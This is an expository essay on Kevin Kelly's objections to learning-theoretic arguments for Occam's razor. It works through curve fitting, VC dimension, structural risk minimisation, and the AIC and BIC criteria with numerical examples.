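# Kevin Kelly's objections to learning-theoretic arguments for Occam's razor

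## The puzzle of simplicity and truth

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer simpler theories among those that fit the evidence. It is named after William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century theologian and logician, whose own advice was about how many entities to admit in theology and metaphysics. Scientists and statisticians now use the term more broadly, to favor theories with fewer causes, fewer adjustable numbers in their equations, or fewer separate assumptions. It is less clear why the razor should work. Many writers on machine learning look for the reason in statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began as the mathematical study of when rules learned from random samples predict well. The philosopher Kevin Kelly accepts the mathematics but denies that it explains how the razor could help anyone find a true theory.

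The usual example is curve-fitting. Suppose a researcher measures a quantity y at five settings of another quantity x, with an instrument accurate to within 0.3.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1.1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 9.1 |

The straight line y = 1 + 2x is within 0.2 of every reading, so it is consistent with the data. So is the slightly bent parabola y = 1 + 2x − 0.01x², whose largest miss is 0.26. A wavy curve of degree four (highest term x⁴) goes through all five points exactly. The curves stay close together within the measured range and separate beyond it. At x = 5 the line gives 11, the parabola 10.75 and the wavy curve 16.1. At x = 50 the line gives 101 and the parabola 76.

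Almost any scientist would choose the line. Part of the reason, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* explains, is that real measurements contain errors, so a curve that fits every reading perfectly is most likely false. That is a good reason to distrust the wavy curve, but not to prefer the line to the parabola. Better instruments would not settle the matter either. If the line is the true law, some parabola is flat enough to fit within the error margins of any finite number of readings, however narrow those margins are. *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity* (Kelly 2007) makes this point about polynomial laws in general.

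Kelly's puzzle is how a preference for simplicity could lead anyone to the truth. Suppose five readings fit both a line and a parabola, and the razor recommends the line because it is simpler. If the parabola were the true law, the readings could be exactly the same, and the razor would still recommend the line. Kelly (2005) argues in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* that an indicator has to be sensitive to what it indicates, and compares the razor to a broken thermometer with no mercury in it. In the abstract of a talk, *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth*, Kelly (2004) describes the thermometer as stuck on a particular reading, which is perhaps the better image. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct whenever the temperature is 20 degrees, but nobody can learn the temperature from it.

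Unlike the stuck thermometer, the razor does respond to evidence, since a reading that no straight line fits would lead the researcher to the parabola. But the reading itself rules out the line. Among the theories that fit the readings, the razor always recommends the simplest, whichever one is true.

Kelly's 2007 article presents the same difficulty as a dilemma, modelled on a paradox about inquiry in Plato's *Meno*. Someone who already knows that the truth is simple doesn't need the razor, and someone who doesn't know it isn't entitled to assume it. Kelly's point is only that nobody knows in advance how complicated the world is, so it could still be simple.

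### Two fields called learning theory

Kelly is a professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University, where he directs the Center for Formal Epistemology, according to the university's page *Kevin Kelly*. He works in formal learning theory, the study of which methods of inquiry are guaranteed to arrive at the correct answer to a question. Despite its name, it is a different subject from statistical learning theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) traces it to work by Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold in the 1960s.

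The encyclopedia's first example is an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all of them are black. A bold method conjectures that all ravens are black after the first black one, and keeps that conjecture unless a non-black raven turns up. A cautious method asserts only what the observations entail. If a white raven appears, both methods reach the right answer. If every raven is black, the bold method has the right answer from the start, while the cautious method never gives one. Formal learning theorists therefore prefer the bold method, although its user can never be certain that the next raven won't be white. The example contains no probabilities and no estimate of how many ravens are enough.

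Statistical learning theory typically addresses a different kind of problem. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, describe a computer that must decide whether a handwritten character is meant to be a Q. The computer receives a sample of scanned characters, each correctly labeled with the intended letter, and selects a rule for classifying new ones. The standard of success is the rule's risk, meaning its expected error on new characters from the same source, and not whether the rule truly describes how people write. The theory's central theorems state how large a sample must be for the selected rule's risk to be close to that of the best available rule, with high probability.

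The two fields thus disagree about what counts as successful inquiry even before the question of simplicity arises. Formal learning theorists have recently extended their methods to random samples, so the use of statistics no longer cleanly separates the fields, but their aims still differ.

### Theories, hypotheses and samples

Kelly's argument depends on distinguishing a theory from a curve. In the polynomial case, he identifies the *structure* of a law with the set of powers of x that have nonzero coefficients. The line y = 1 + 2x has a constant term and a term in x, and adding a term in x² gives a parabola with a different structure. Choosing a theory in this sense means choosing a structure, and the theory is true if the structure is right, whatever the exact coefficients. In other sciences, the structure may be the list of variables that matter or the pattern of causes among them.

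A *hypothesis* has all its numbers filled in and so yields a definite prediction for every x, as y = 1 + 2x does. A *hypothesis class*, which statisticians call a model, is the set of hypotheses from which a method chooses. The straight lines, y = a + bx, form a class with two adjustable numbers, and the curves y = a + bx + cx² form a class with three. Fitting a line to the readings means choosing the member of the class of lines that comes closest to them.

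One class of curves can contain another even when the corresponding theories contradict each other. The class of curves y = a + bx + cx² contains every straight line, because c can be zero, so its best member always fits a sample at least as well as the best line does. But the theory that the law is quadratic contradicts the theory that it is linear, because a quadratic law needs a nonzero c. Statistical learning theory compares classes by how many patterns their members can fit, whereas Kelly asks which of the contradictory theories is true.

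Statistical learning theory assumes that each observation is drawn at random from an unknown probability distribution, called the *sampling distribution*. In the running example, suppose that x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, and that y is 1 + 2x plus a random disturbance. The sampling distribution then covers both how often each value of x occurs and how y scatters around the line at that value. The disturbance is *noise*, random variation in the outcome that the input does not determine. The values of x that the researcher sees are also random, and they would be even if there were no noise and every reading lay exactly on the line.

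Observations are *independent and identically distributed* when they all come from the same distribution and no draw affects another. An instrument that slowly drifts out of adjustment breaks this condition, and so does a researcher who picks the next setting of x after looking at the last result. Strictly speaking, the five settings in the table break it too, since the researcher chose them by hand. Kelly's objection about action is directed at this assumption.

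If the true law is the line, the wavy curve has followed the disturbances in the five readings. It has no error on the sample, but at x = 3.5 it gives about 7.67 where the line gives 8, so it does worse than the line on new readings taken there. Statisticians call this *overfitting*, which means choosing a hypothesis that fits the sample better than a rival but has higher risk. The learning-theoretic case for simplicity is essentially that it helps avoid overfitting.

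### Three things a researcher might want

A person who prefers the simpler theory may want to predict more data of the same kind, predict the effects of an action, or find the true theory. Mayo-Wilson and Kelly (2010) distinguish these goals with an example in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*. A regression equation, a formula fitted to past observations, may accurately predict cancer rates from the prevalence of ashtrays. It will do well on new cases as long as people go on smoking and using ashtrays as before. Kelly calls this passive prediction because the person predicting does not interfere with the source of the data.

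Now suppose a government bans ashtrays. The same equation would predict that cancer will fall with the number of ashtrays, which would be badly wrong if smokers kept smoking. The ban has changed the relation between ashtrays and cancer that the equation relied on. A true causal theory, in which smoking produces both the ashtrays and the cancers, would have given the right forecast and explained why ashtrays predicted cancer well before the ban.

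A theory can accurately predict passively observed data without being even approximately true. Suppose we subtract 0.0001x² from the line in the running example. Between x = 0 and x = 4, the resulting curve stays within 0.0016 of the line, so a method that estimated either one when the other was true would predict almost perfectly in that range. The estimate would still have the wrong structure, with one term too many or too few. Kelly's 2005 draft claims more generally that the match between theories can be arbitrarily bad while the match between their sampling distributions is arbitrarily good.

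How much this matters depends partly on one's view of science. Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, even about the parts of the world nobody can observe. Critics reply that incompatible theories could explain all the same observations, and realists often answer that simplicity is a reason to reject the rivals. That answer works only if simplicity is a guide to truth, so a defence of the razor that establishes only accurate prediction doesn't help them. Instrumentalists ask only that a theory predict well, so they don't need the razor to lead to truth. But Mayo-Wilson and Kelly point out that even an instrumentalist would be disappointed to learn that the razor has no bearing on questions of policy.

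### The objections and their target

Kelly stated his objections compactly in *Ockham's Razor, Truth, and Information*, a chapter in a 2008 handbook on the philosophy of information. Tom Sterkenburg quotes the main passages in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024). Kelly writes that the razor "should help one to select the true theory from among the alternatives" (p. 329), and objects that arguments from risk concern only passive prediction (p. 335). He adds that people act on their beliefs, and that their actions can alter the sampling distribution from which they drew their conclusions (p. 335). He also objects that the argument from overfitting "depends, essentially, upon noise in the data", whereas one would prefer a connection between simplicity and truth that did not rest on randomness.

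All three complaints are already in the 2007 article, and Mayo-Wilson and Kelly repeat them in 2010. They also sharpen the objection about truth, noting that a simpler theory can improve predictions even when the researcher *knows* that the truth is complex. In that case, better predictions cannot be a sign that the simpler theory is true.

Kelly does not dispute the theorems. In a 2005 draft, he calls the argument from overfitting principled and a priori, so long as the purpose is to estimate a sampling distribution. He objects to using the argument for more than that. In *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni applied structural risk minimisation (SRM), Vapnik's method of weighing a rule's fit to the sample against the capacity of the class it comes from, to problems in philosophy. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson fault them for extending it from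 predicting the next observation to inferring true theories, "which SRM was never intended to do". They cite Vapnik's own remark that even someone who knows the degree of a polynomial must often choose a lower degree when observations are few. This is sound advice for prediction, but a method for finding the true degree could hardly recommend it.

The reviewers' most striking example is Harman and Kulkarni's claim that the method may give us reason to think that we are not brains in vats, that is, disembodied brains fed artificial experiences. For any scientific hypothesis, there is a brain-in-a-vat hypothesis that predicts exactly the same observations, so predictive accuracy cannot favour either. According to the review, Harman and Kulkarni reach their conclusion by also assuming that all brain-in-a-vat hypotheses are equally simple, although the scientific hypotheses they imitate vary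 endlessly in simplicity. The reviewers concede that failing to refute the sceptic is hardly a serious objection to Vapnik's theory. The polynomial example is more telling, because there the true and false theories make different predictions and the method may still favour the false one.

Sterkenburg, who defends a qualified argument for simplicity from statistical learning theory, calls Kelly's points well taken. He sees them as concerns about the theory's scope, and thinks a person who accepts its predictive aim and sampling assumptions can still accept the argument. So the two disagree little about the mathematics, but they differ over how much of what people want from Occam's razor the theory covers.

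Kelly himself defends Occam's razor on the grounds that a preference for simple theories lets an inquirer reach the true one with the fewest changes of mind in the worst case. This defence does not imply that the simplest theory available today is true.

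## How learning theory argues for simplicity

Statistical learning theorists usually begin with classification, where the mathematics is simplest, so the handwritten Q is a convenient example. A rule's risk is the chance that it misclassifies a new character. Researchers don't know the sampling distribution, so they can't calculate this risk and have to estimate it from the rule's *empirical risk*, the share of the sample it misclassifies. The argument for simplicity comes from working out when this estimate is reliable.

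### Why a good record can mislead

If the researcher chooses one rule before seeing the sample, its risk is easy to estimate. Each character is then an independent trial in which the rule errs with a fixed probability, so by the law of large numbers the share of errors approaches that probability as the sample grows. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 bounds how quickly this happens. For a sample of m characters, the chance that the rule's empirical risk and its risk differ by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With 1,000 characters, whatever the sampling distribution, the chance of a gap of 0.05 or more is below 1.4%, and there is at least a 95% chance that the gap will be no more than 0.043.

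Researchers usually look at the sample first and choose a rule because it does well there, and Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a rule chosen that way. If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right. That person's empirical risk is zero, but their risk on the next toss is still one half. The law of large numbers holds for each guesser separately, but not for whoever did best, because that person was picked for their good record.

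*Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives a starker example. A number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and its label is −1 if it is below 0.5 and +1 otherwise. The learner memorises the sample. It repeats the stored label for any x in the sample and answers +1 for every other x. Its empirical risk is zero on every sample, but its risk is one half, no better than guessing. More data doesn't help, because a new x will practically never match a stored one exactly.

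The memoriser can do this because it can choose from every conceivable rule. Whatever the sample, at least one of those rules fits it perfectly but is useless elsewhere. Vapnik and Chervonenkis addressed the problem by limiting the rules a learner can choose from.

### A guarantee for every rule at once

A hypothesis class has *uniform convergence* if a large enough sample is very likely to give accurate estimates of the risks of all its rules at once. More precisely, for any margin ε and any small probability δ, there must be a sample size beyond which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has an empirical risk within ε of its true risk. The same sample size must work for every possible sampling distribution. Because the guarantee covers every rule at once, it also covers the one the researcher chooses, however they choose it.

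For a class with a finite number of rules, N, the proof is short. The chance that at least one rule has a misleading record is no greater than the sum of the N separate chances, so it is at most 2N·exp(−2mε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin:

ε = √( (ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

The margin depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so a class can be very large before the margin becomes useless. With 1,000 characters and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043 for a single rule, 0.064 for a class of 100 rules and 0.113 for a class of 3.5 billion.

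The most obvious way to use the sample is *empirical risk minimisation*, which means choosing the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on it. Uniform convergence makes this sensible. Suppose the class has 100 rules, so that the margin is 0.064. The chosen rule's risk is at most 0.064 above its empirical risk. Its empirical risk is the lowest in the class, so it is no higher than that of the best rule (the one with the lowest risk). The best rule's empirical risk is at most 0.064 above its risk. With probability at least 95%, the chosen rule's risk is therefore at most about 0.13 above the best rule's.

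In a 2026 sequel to the paper on Occam's razor, Sterkenburg separates two benefits here. The researcher can see from the sample roughly how good the chosen rule is, and the chosen rule is nearly as good as any in the class. The second benefit is a *model-relative guarantee*, so if all the rules in the class are bad, the researcher only gets one of the less bad ones. The first benefit gives some protection against this, because a bad class will probably produce a high empirical risk.

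These probabilities describe the procedure before anyone draws the sample. Once a researcher has a particular rule and its record, it doesn't strictly follow that this rule has a 95% chance of lying within the margin. A conclusion about that rule takes a further step, such as arguing that it could lie outside the margin only if the sample were so unusual that it is reasonable to rule it out. Ordinary confidence intervals have the same limitation, and Sterkenburg accepts it as part of the framework.

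### Capacity and the VC dimension

The formula above doesn't help with an infinite class, such as the straight lines. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by counting the different ways a class can label a sample, so that rules that label it identically count as one. A sample of ten characters, for example, has 1,024 possible yes-or-no labelings. A class *shatters* a sample if its rules can produce every possible labeling of it. The *VC dimension* of a class, named after its inventors, is the size of the largest sample the class can shatter, or infinite if there is no largest.

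Suppose we measure each character's width and darkness, so that every character is a point on a plane. Each rule is a straight line across the plane, with yes on one side and no on the other. Three points at the corners of a triangle have eight possible labelings, and some line produces each of them. Any four points have at least one labeling that no line produces. If they form a four-sided figure, no line can put two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line can separate it from them. So the VC dimension of this class is three. Curved boundaries can shatter larger samples, and the class of all polynomial boundaries, with no limit on their degree, can shatter samples of any size.

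If a class can shatter the sample, one of its rules would have fitted perfectly whatever the labels had been, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the researcher has found anything. But a close fit from a class that can explain few patterns is unlikely to be a coincidence, according to von Luxburg and Schölkopf.

Once the sample is larger than a class's VC dimension, the number of labelings the class can produce grows far more slowly than the number of possible labelings. A class with a VC dimension of three can label 2,000 points in at most about 1.3 billion ways, while the number of possible labelings has 603 digits.

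The count can then take the place of N in the earlier proof, by a trick that von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain. A rule's risk depends on its answers to every possible character, not only those in the sample, so the proof replaces the risk with the rule's error on a second, imaginary sample of the same size. If a rule has nearly the same error on two independent samples, both errors are probably close to its risk. The comparison involves only the characters in the two samples together, which the class can label in a finite number of ways. This is why the sum above used 2,000 points for a sample of 1,000.

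The result is the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory*. A class has uniform convergence if its VC dimension is finite, and only then. Finite VC dimension is also exactly the condition under which some method, and in particular empirical risk minimisation, can guarantee a rule close to the best in the class from a sample whose size the researcher can work out in advance. The theorem also has a quantitative form, in which the margin is at most a constant multiple of

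√( (VCdim − log δ) / m )

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this expression is about 0.08 for a VC dimension of 3, 0.18 for 30 and 0.55 for 300. Because of the constant, these figures are meaningful only in comparison with each other. Halving the margin for a given class takes four times as much data. Sterkenburg states the theorem with a matching lower bound, so the sample size needed for the guarantee does grow in proportion to VCdim − log δ, and the dependence on VC dimension is not an artifact of the proof.

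The guarantee holds for every sampling distribution, including strange ones that no scientist will ever encounter. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that this makes the guarantee loose, so in practice a researcher may do well with much less data than the theorem requires.

### Small classes can be too small

A small class may contain no good rules, so low capacity is not the only thing that matters. If it were, the best class would contain a single rule, and there would be nothing to learn from the data.

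No method can choose a hypothesis with lower risk than the best possible hypothesis of any kind. Even that hypothesis will make mistakes if the same measurements sometimes come from a Q and sometimes from an O. The rest of the chosen hypothesis's risk has two parts. The *approximation error* is the risk of the best hypothesis in the class minus the risk of the best possible one. The *estimation error* is the risk of the chosen hypothesis minus the risk of the best one in the class.

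Suppose the true law is y = 1 + 2x plus noise, with x equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 4, and error is the squared distance between the predicted and the observed y. A researcher who considers only constant predictions can do no better than y = 5, which has an average squared error 5.33 higher than that of the true line. No amount of data will reduce this gap, which is called approximation error, or underfitting. The class of lines has no approximation error here, and neither does the class of degree-four curves, since it contains every line. But a researcher who fits a degree-four curve to a handful of readings will have more estimation error than one who fits a line, which is the overfitting seen in the wavy curve.

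Enlarging a class of hypotheses can only reduce its approximation error, but it usually increases the estimation error. Learning theory's theorems bound the estimation error without any knowledge of the sampling distribution, whereas the approximation error depends on what the world is like. The researcher therefore has to judge from knowledge of the subject whether a class is likely to contain a good hypothesis.

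### Charging for capacity

Vapnik's *structural risk minimisation* uses the data to make part of that judgement. Before seeing the sample, the researcher chooses a series of classes of increasing capacity, such as polynomials of degree one, two, three and so on. The method adds each hypothesis's empirical risk to the margin for its class and selects the hypothesis with the smallest sum. This sum is an upper bound on the hypothesis's risk, so the selected hypothesis has the best guarantee.

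Because the guarantee now has to hold for several classes together, the researcher must divide the allowed probability of failure among them. Each class gets a weight, and the weights add up to no more than one. With two classes of weight one half, and a total allowance of 5%, each class has an allowance of 2.5%. In the formula for finite classes, this replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2/δ) + ln 2:

risk ≤ empirical risk + √( (ln N + ln(2/δ) + ln 2) / 2m )

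Suppose the computer looking for Qs records 20 yes-or-no features of each character, such as whether it has a closed loop or a tail. A rule can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, so there are 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion. A handwriting expert has picked out 100 of them in advance as the most plausible. The researcher then collects 1,000 labeled characters and finds the best-fitting rule among the 100 and the best-fitting rule among all 3.5 billion.

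| Class | Empirical risk | Margin | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 rules | 0.15 | 0.067 | 0.217 |
| 3²⁰ rules | 0.12 | 0.115 | 0.235 |

Empirical risk minimisation over all the rules would select the one with an error of 0.12. Structural risk minimisation selects the expert's rule, although that rule makes 30 more mistakes on the sample. The larger class fits better by 0.03, but its margin is wider by 0.048, which outweighs the improvement in fit.

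The preference for the smaller class weakens as the sample grows. If the researcher collected 4,000 characters and found the same two error rates, the bounds would be 0.184 for the small class and 0.177 for the large one, so the method would switch to the larger class. The switch happens at roughly 2,500 characters. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson stress that Vapnik intended the method mainly for small samples. He recommended it even for classes of finite VC dimension when the sample is too small to give a tight bound.

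The example has two limits. First, the bound of 0.217 holds only if the expert chose the 100 rules without looking at the sample. If the researcher had collected the characters first and then listed 100 rules that fitted them, the rules would in effect have come from the larger class. Second, a rule with a better guarantee isn't always a better rule. The true risk could be 0.13 for the rule from the large class and 0.16 for the expert's rule. The researcher can't tell this from the sample, and so relies on the guarantee.

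Some learning theorists doubt that low capacity should count as simplicity. For polynomials, at least, ranking by capacity agrees with the ordinary ranking by simplicity, since VC dimension increases with degree.

### Akaike's criterion

Philosophers of science mostly met this style of argument in a different form, through a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, measures fit by *likelihood*, which is the probability (or probability density) that a curve, together with an assumption about the noise, gives to the observed data. To score a class of curves, the researcher finds the member with the highest likelihood, takes the logarithm and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters:

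AIC = log-likelihood − number of parameters

The class with the highest score wins. (Many textbooks multiply the formula by −2 and look for the lowest score, which gives the same ranking.)

The score subtracts the number of parameters because a curve fits the data used to choose it better than it will fit new data. Fitting k parameters raises the log-likelihood of the sample, on average, about k/2 above what the best parameter values would give. On a fresh sample of the same size, the fitted values do worse than the best ones, again by about k/2. So the fit to the sample overstates the fit to new data by about k, and subtracting k corrects for this. Kelly's 2005 draft describes the score as an almost unbiased estimate of a quantity whose maximum gives the lowest expected error in estimating the sampling distribution. "Unbiased" means right on average over many samples, though the score for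 any one sample can be well off.

The five readings from the curve-fitting example show how it works. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.15, so about 95% of readings fall within 0.3 of the true value. The scores below leave out a constant that is the same for every curve.

| Curve | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | −2.38 | −4.38 |
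| Parabola | 3 | −2.23 | −5.23 |
| Cubic | 4 | −2.15 | −6.15 |
| Degree four | 5 | 0 | −5.00 |

The best-fitting parabola improves on the best-fitting line by only about 0.15, less than the penalty of 1 for its extra parameter. The degree-four curve goes through every reading and improves on the line by 2.38, but the penalty for its three extra parameters is 3, so the line scores best. This result depends on what the researcher assumes about the noise. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the line's misses would be too large to attribute comfortably to instrument error, and the same five readings would favour the degree-four curve.

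Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober brought Akaike's result into the philosophy of science with *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They argued that data can support a choice about the form of a curve, because fit and the number of parameters together provide an estimate of how accurately each class of curves will predict. On the traditional view, data could not support such a choice, so a scientist who preferred a line to a parabola had to appeal to something else, such as prior probabilities, a background theory or a taste for simplicity. On Forster and Sober's account, the aim of accurate prediction is reason enough to penalize the more complex class, because its fit overstates its predictive accuracy more.

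They thought the same reasoning could explain why scientists value unified theories and dislike ad hoc ones. A theory that covers two sets of observations with one set of constants has fewer parameters than two separate theories, and an ad hoc amendment adds a parameter to fit a few awkward data points. John Norton, who is sceptical of most appeals to simplicity, writes in *Simplicity in Model Selection* that their article came as "quite a revelation" to philosophers of science. Philosophers had mostly treated simplicity as an abstruse notion that called for deep insight, and the article offered a mechanical rule.

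AIC and structural risk minimisation both correct the fit for the flexibility of the model class, and Kelly and Mayo-Wilson see structural risk minimisation as a generalisation of methods like AIC. AIC requires classes that assign probabilities to the data, and its correction is usually an approximation that improves as the sample grows. Vapnik's bounds, which structural risk minimisation uses, hold for any sample size and any sampling distribution, but they are much more conservative. Even with unlimited data, AIC may fail to settle on the true model.

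### The argument in steps

The capacity-based version is the more general of the two, and the rest of the debate is mostly about it. It has five premises.

1. The researcher wants a hypothesis with low risk under the fixed sampling distribution that produced the sample.
2. The researcher doesn't know that distribution, and so can observe a hypothesis's empirical risk but not its risk.
3. For a class of finite capacity, it is very probable that every hypothesis has a risk no higher than its empirical risk plus a margin. The margin grows with the capacity of the class and shrinks as the sample gets larger.
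4. If two classes fit the sample equally well, the one with less capacity therefore comes with the better guarantee. A class with more capacity has the better guarantee only if it improves the fit by more than it widens the margin.
5. A researcher who can't observe risk should choose the hypothesis with the best guarantee.

On this argument, the researcher should therefore choose from the class with less capacity, unless a class with more capacity fits the sample better by more than the difference between their margins. The aim is to keep risk low under the one sampling distribution that produced the data.

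## Good prediction without the true theory

Kelly's first objection starts from that aim and has three steps.

1. A researcher who wants low risk sometimes does better with a simple theory that they know to be false than with a complex theory that they know to be true.
2. Someone who knows the true theory and still has reason to use a different one must be aiming at something other than the true theory.
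3. So the success of simple theories in keeping risk low doesn't explain how a preference for simplicity could help anyone find the true theory.

### God's gift

Kelly defends the opening step in the 2005 draft with a thought experiment. In it, God gives a researcher the true theory behind the data, and the theory is complex. It might still overfit, in which case an oversimplified theory would predict better. A theory in Kelly's sense includes the form of the law but not its coefficients. The researcher has to estimate those from the sample, and with few observations the estimates will be poor.

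Suppose a quantity has a true mean of 0.1, and each reading equals the mean plus noise with a variance of 1. God tells the researcher that the mean isn't zero, but not what it is. The researcher could estimate the mean by averaging n readings, which gives an expected squared error of 1/n because the average varies from sample to sample. Or the researcher could assume that the mean is zero anyway, which gives a squared error of 0.01 however many readings there are.

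With 25 readings, the estimate has an expected squared error of 0.04, four times that of the false assumption. The two errors are equal at 100 readings, and at 400 the estimate's error is 0.0025. So the researcher needs more than 100 readings before the true theory predicts better than the false assumption.

The same thing happens with curves. Suppose the parabola from the curve-fitting example, y = 1 + 2x − 0.01x², is the true law, x falls at random between 0 and 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. Leaving out the bend adds about 0.00014 to the average squared error. Estimating one more coefficient from n readings adds about 0.0225/n. A fitted line therefore predicts better than a fitted parabola until the researcher has about 160 readings, even if she knows that the law is quadratic.

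Vapnik's remark about choosing a lower degree than the true one describes this situation. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson conclude from it that risk minimisation "typically urges selection of a false hypothesis" from a class of lower capacity. "Typically" is a little strong, since the choice depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 readings of this parabola, risk minimisation would favour the true form.

A researcher who learns the true theory from God can accept it and still predict well. The true theory rules out a mean of exactly zero but allows a mean of 0.000001, which predicts practically as well as zero. AIC and structural risk minimisation don't offer this option, because they judge each class by the member that fits the sample best. Strictly, then, wanting low risk doesn't force anyone to adopt a false theory, but it gives them no reason to care whether the theory is true, which is all Kelly's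 argument requires.

It matters to the argument that the researcher already knows the true theory. Every method of inferring theories from data, including Kelly's, will sometimes lead to a false simple theory, because a small effect may not have shown up yet. Someone who wants the true theory will drop the false one as soon as God reveals the answer, but someone who wants good predictions from 25 readings will rightly keep it.

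### Small errors in prediction, whole errors in theory

Kelly's more general explanation for the gap is that error in a theory is discontinuous with error in prediction. Suppose the true law is y = 5 + bx, with x uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, and a researcher believes y is constant. Even the best constant prediction has an average squared error 1.33b² higher than the true law's. The difference is 1.33 for a slope of 1, 0.0133 for a slope of 0.1 and about 0.000000013 for a slope of 0.0001. If the noise has a variance of 1, the researcher would need about 75 million readings before estimating a slope of 0.0001 gave better predictions on average than ignoring it.

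Another way to measure a theory's error is to count the terms it wrongly includes or omits. By this measure, the constant theory is wrong by one term whether the slope is 1 or 0.0001, and the count is zero only when the slope is exactly zero. More data shrinks the margins in Vapnik's bounds, but at every sample size some nonzero slopes are too small to make a noticeable difference to risk.

Kelly thinks an error that small can matter. He mentions a tiny human foible that advertisers or stock traders could exploit for tremendous gain. The gain comes from acting on the effect, not from predicting the data as they stand.

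Theoretical error could also be measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another and the one behind AIC. Scientific realists often say that successful theories are "truthlike", and Fatollahi (2023), in *Akaike and the No Miracle Argument for Scientific Realism*, proposes to understand truthlikeness in terms of this divergence. On this proposal, the constant theory is very nearly true when the slope is 0.0001, and the error does not jump as the slope moves away from zero. Predictive success is then evidence of truthlikeness. But two theories that give the same probabilities to all observations are also equally truthlike, even if one of them is wrong about every cause. A realist who cares about causes therefore still needs some other connection between simplicity and truth.

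### AIC and BIC with unlimited data

A method that favours a false theory at 25 readings might still select the true one given more data. Statisticians call a method *consistent* if its chance of reaching the right answer approaches one as the sample grows. AIC isn't consistent, and the reason is easiest to see in the zero-mean case.

Suppose the true mean is exactly zero and the researcher uses AIC to decide whether to include a parameter for it. Let Z be √n times the average of the n readings. Because the noise has a variance of 1, Z has a standard normal distribution. Estimating the mean instead of setting it to zero raises the log-likelihood by Z²/2, and AIC subtracts 1 for the extra parameter. The researcher therefore includes the parameter whenever Z² is greater than 2, which has a probability of 0.157. This probability doesn't depend on n, so a researcher with a million readings is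 as likely to include the nonexistent effect as one with ten.

If two independent quantities both have mean zero, the researcher must leave out both parameters to get the right answer. The chance of that is 0.843 × 0.843, or about 71%, again at every sample size.

Kelly's draft describes the same example differently. Kelly writes that AIC "doesn't come close to converging" to the simplest theory, in which both means are zero, which matches the calculation. But Kelly adds that AIC starts out very optimistic about that theory, becomes sceptical at a sample size of around 200 and remains so. With known noise, AIC's chance of choosing the simplest theory stays at 71%, which is neither very optimistic nor sceptical. AIC would turn sceptical near 200 if one of the means were really 0.1, because its chance of including that mean's parameter passes one half at about that sample size. But the simplest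 theory would then be false, and the scepticism would be correct.

Kelly also warns that AIC is not guaranteed to converge even to the true sampling distribution. In this example it does, because the researcher estimates each mean as either zero or the average of the readings, and that average approaches zero as readings accumulate. The predictions therefore approach the best possible, while AIC still selects a wrong theory 29% of the time. This supports Kelly's main point better than an example in which the predictions failed too.

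The usual alternative is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978. Sober (2002), in *What is the Problem of Simplicity?*, compares it with AIC. For a class with k parameters and a sample of n observations, BIC replaces AIC's penalty of k with one that depends on n:

BIC = log-likelihood − k·ln(n)/2

With eight or more observations, BIC has the heavier penalty, which keeps growing with the sample size. Under BIC, the researcher includes the parameter only if Z² is greater than ln(n). When the true mean is zero, Z has the same distribution at every sample size while the threshold rises, so the chance of wrongly including the parameter goes to zero. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC*, a note on the US Census Bureau's website, gives the general condition that the penalty on each parameter grows without limit while the larger model's advantage in fit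 stays bounded.

The table gives the chance that a researcher includes the parameter under each criterion, first when the true mean is zero and then when it is 0.1.

| Readings | Mean 0, AIC | Mean 0, BIC | Mean 0.1, AIC | Mean 0.1, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16% | 7% | 21% | 11% |
| 100 | 16% | 3% | 35% | 13% |
| 400 | 16% | 1% | 72% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1% | 96% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |

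BIC selects the true theory in the long run, whether or not the mean is zero. But with 400 readings and a true mean of 0.1, BIC usually selects the theory that the mean is zero, even though estimating the mean predicts much better. The expected squared error is about 0.008 with BIC and 0.004 with AIC, compared with 0.0025 for a researcher who always estimates the mean.

The statistician Yuhong Yang proved in 2005 that no penalty removes this conflict. In regression problems, a method of choosing among models can't both be consistent and achieve the best possible rate at which prediction error shrinks in the worst case over all the laws that might be true. In the example of the mean, a researcher who always estimates it has an expected squared error of 1/n whatever its true value. With AIC, the error is at most about 1.65/n. With BIC, the worst case is about 2.8/n at 100 readings, 5.2/n at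 10,000 and 7.7/n at a million, and the multiple keeps rising. The error is largest when the true mean lies just below what BIC can reliably detect. To become ever surer of leaving out effects that don't exist, a researcher has to keep raising the threshold for including an effect, and so leaves out some real effects that matter for prediction.

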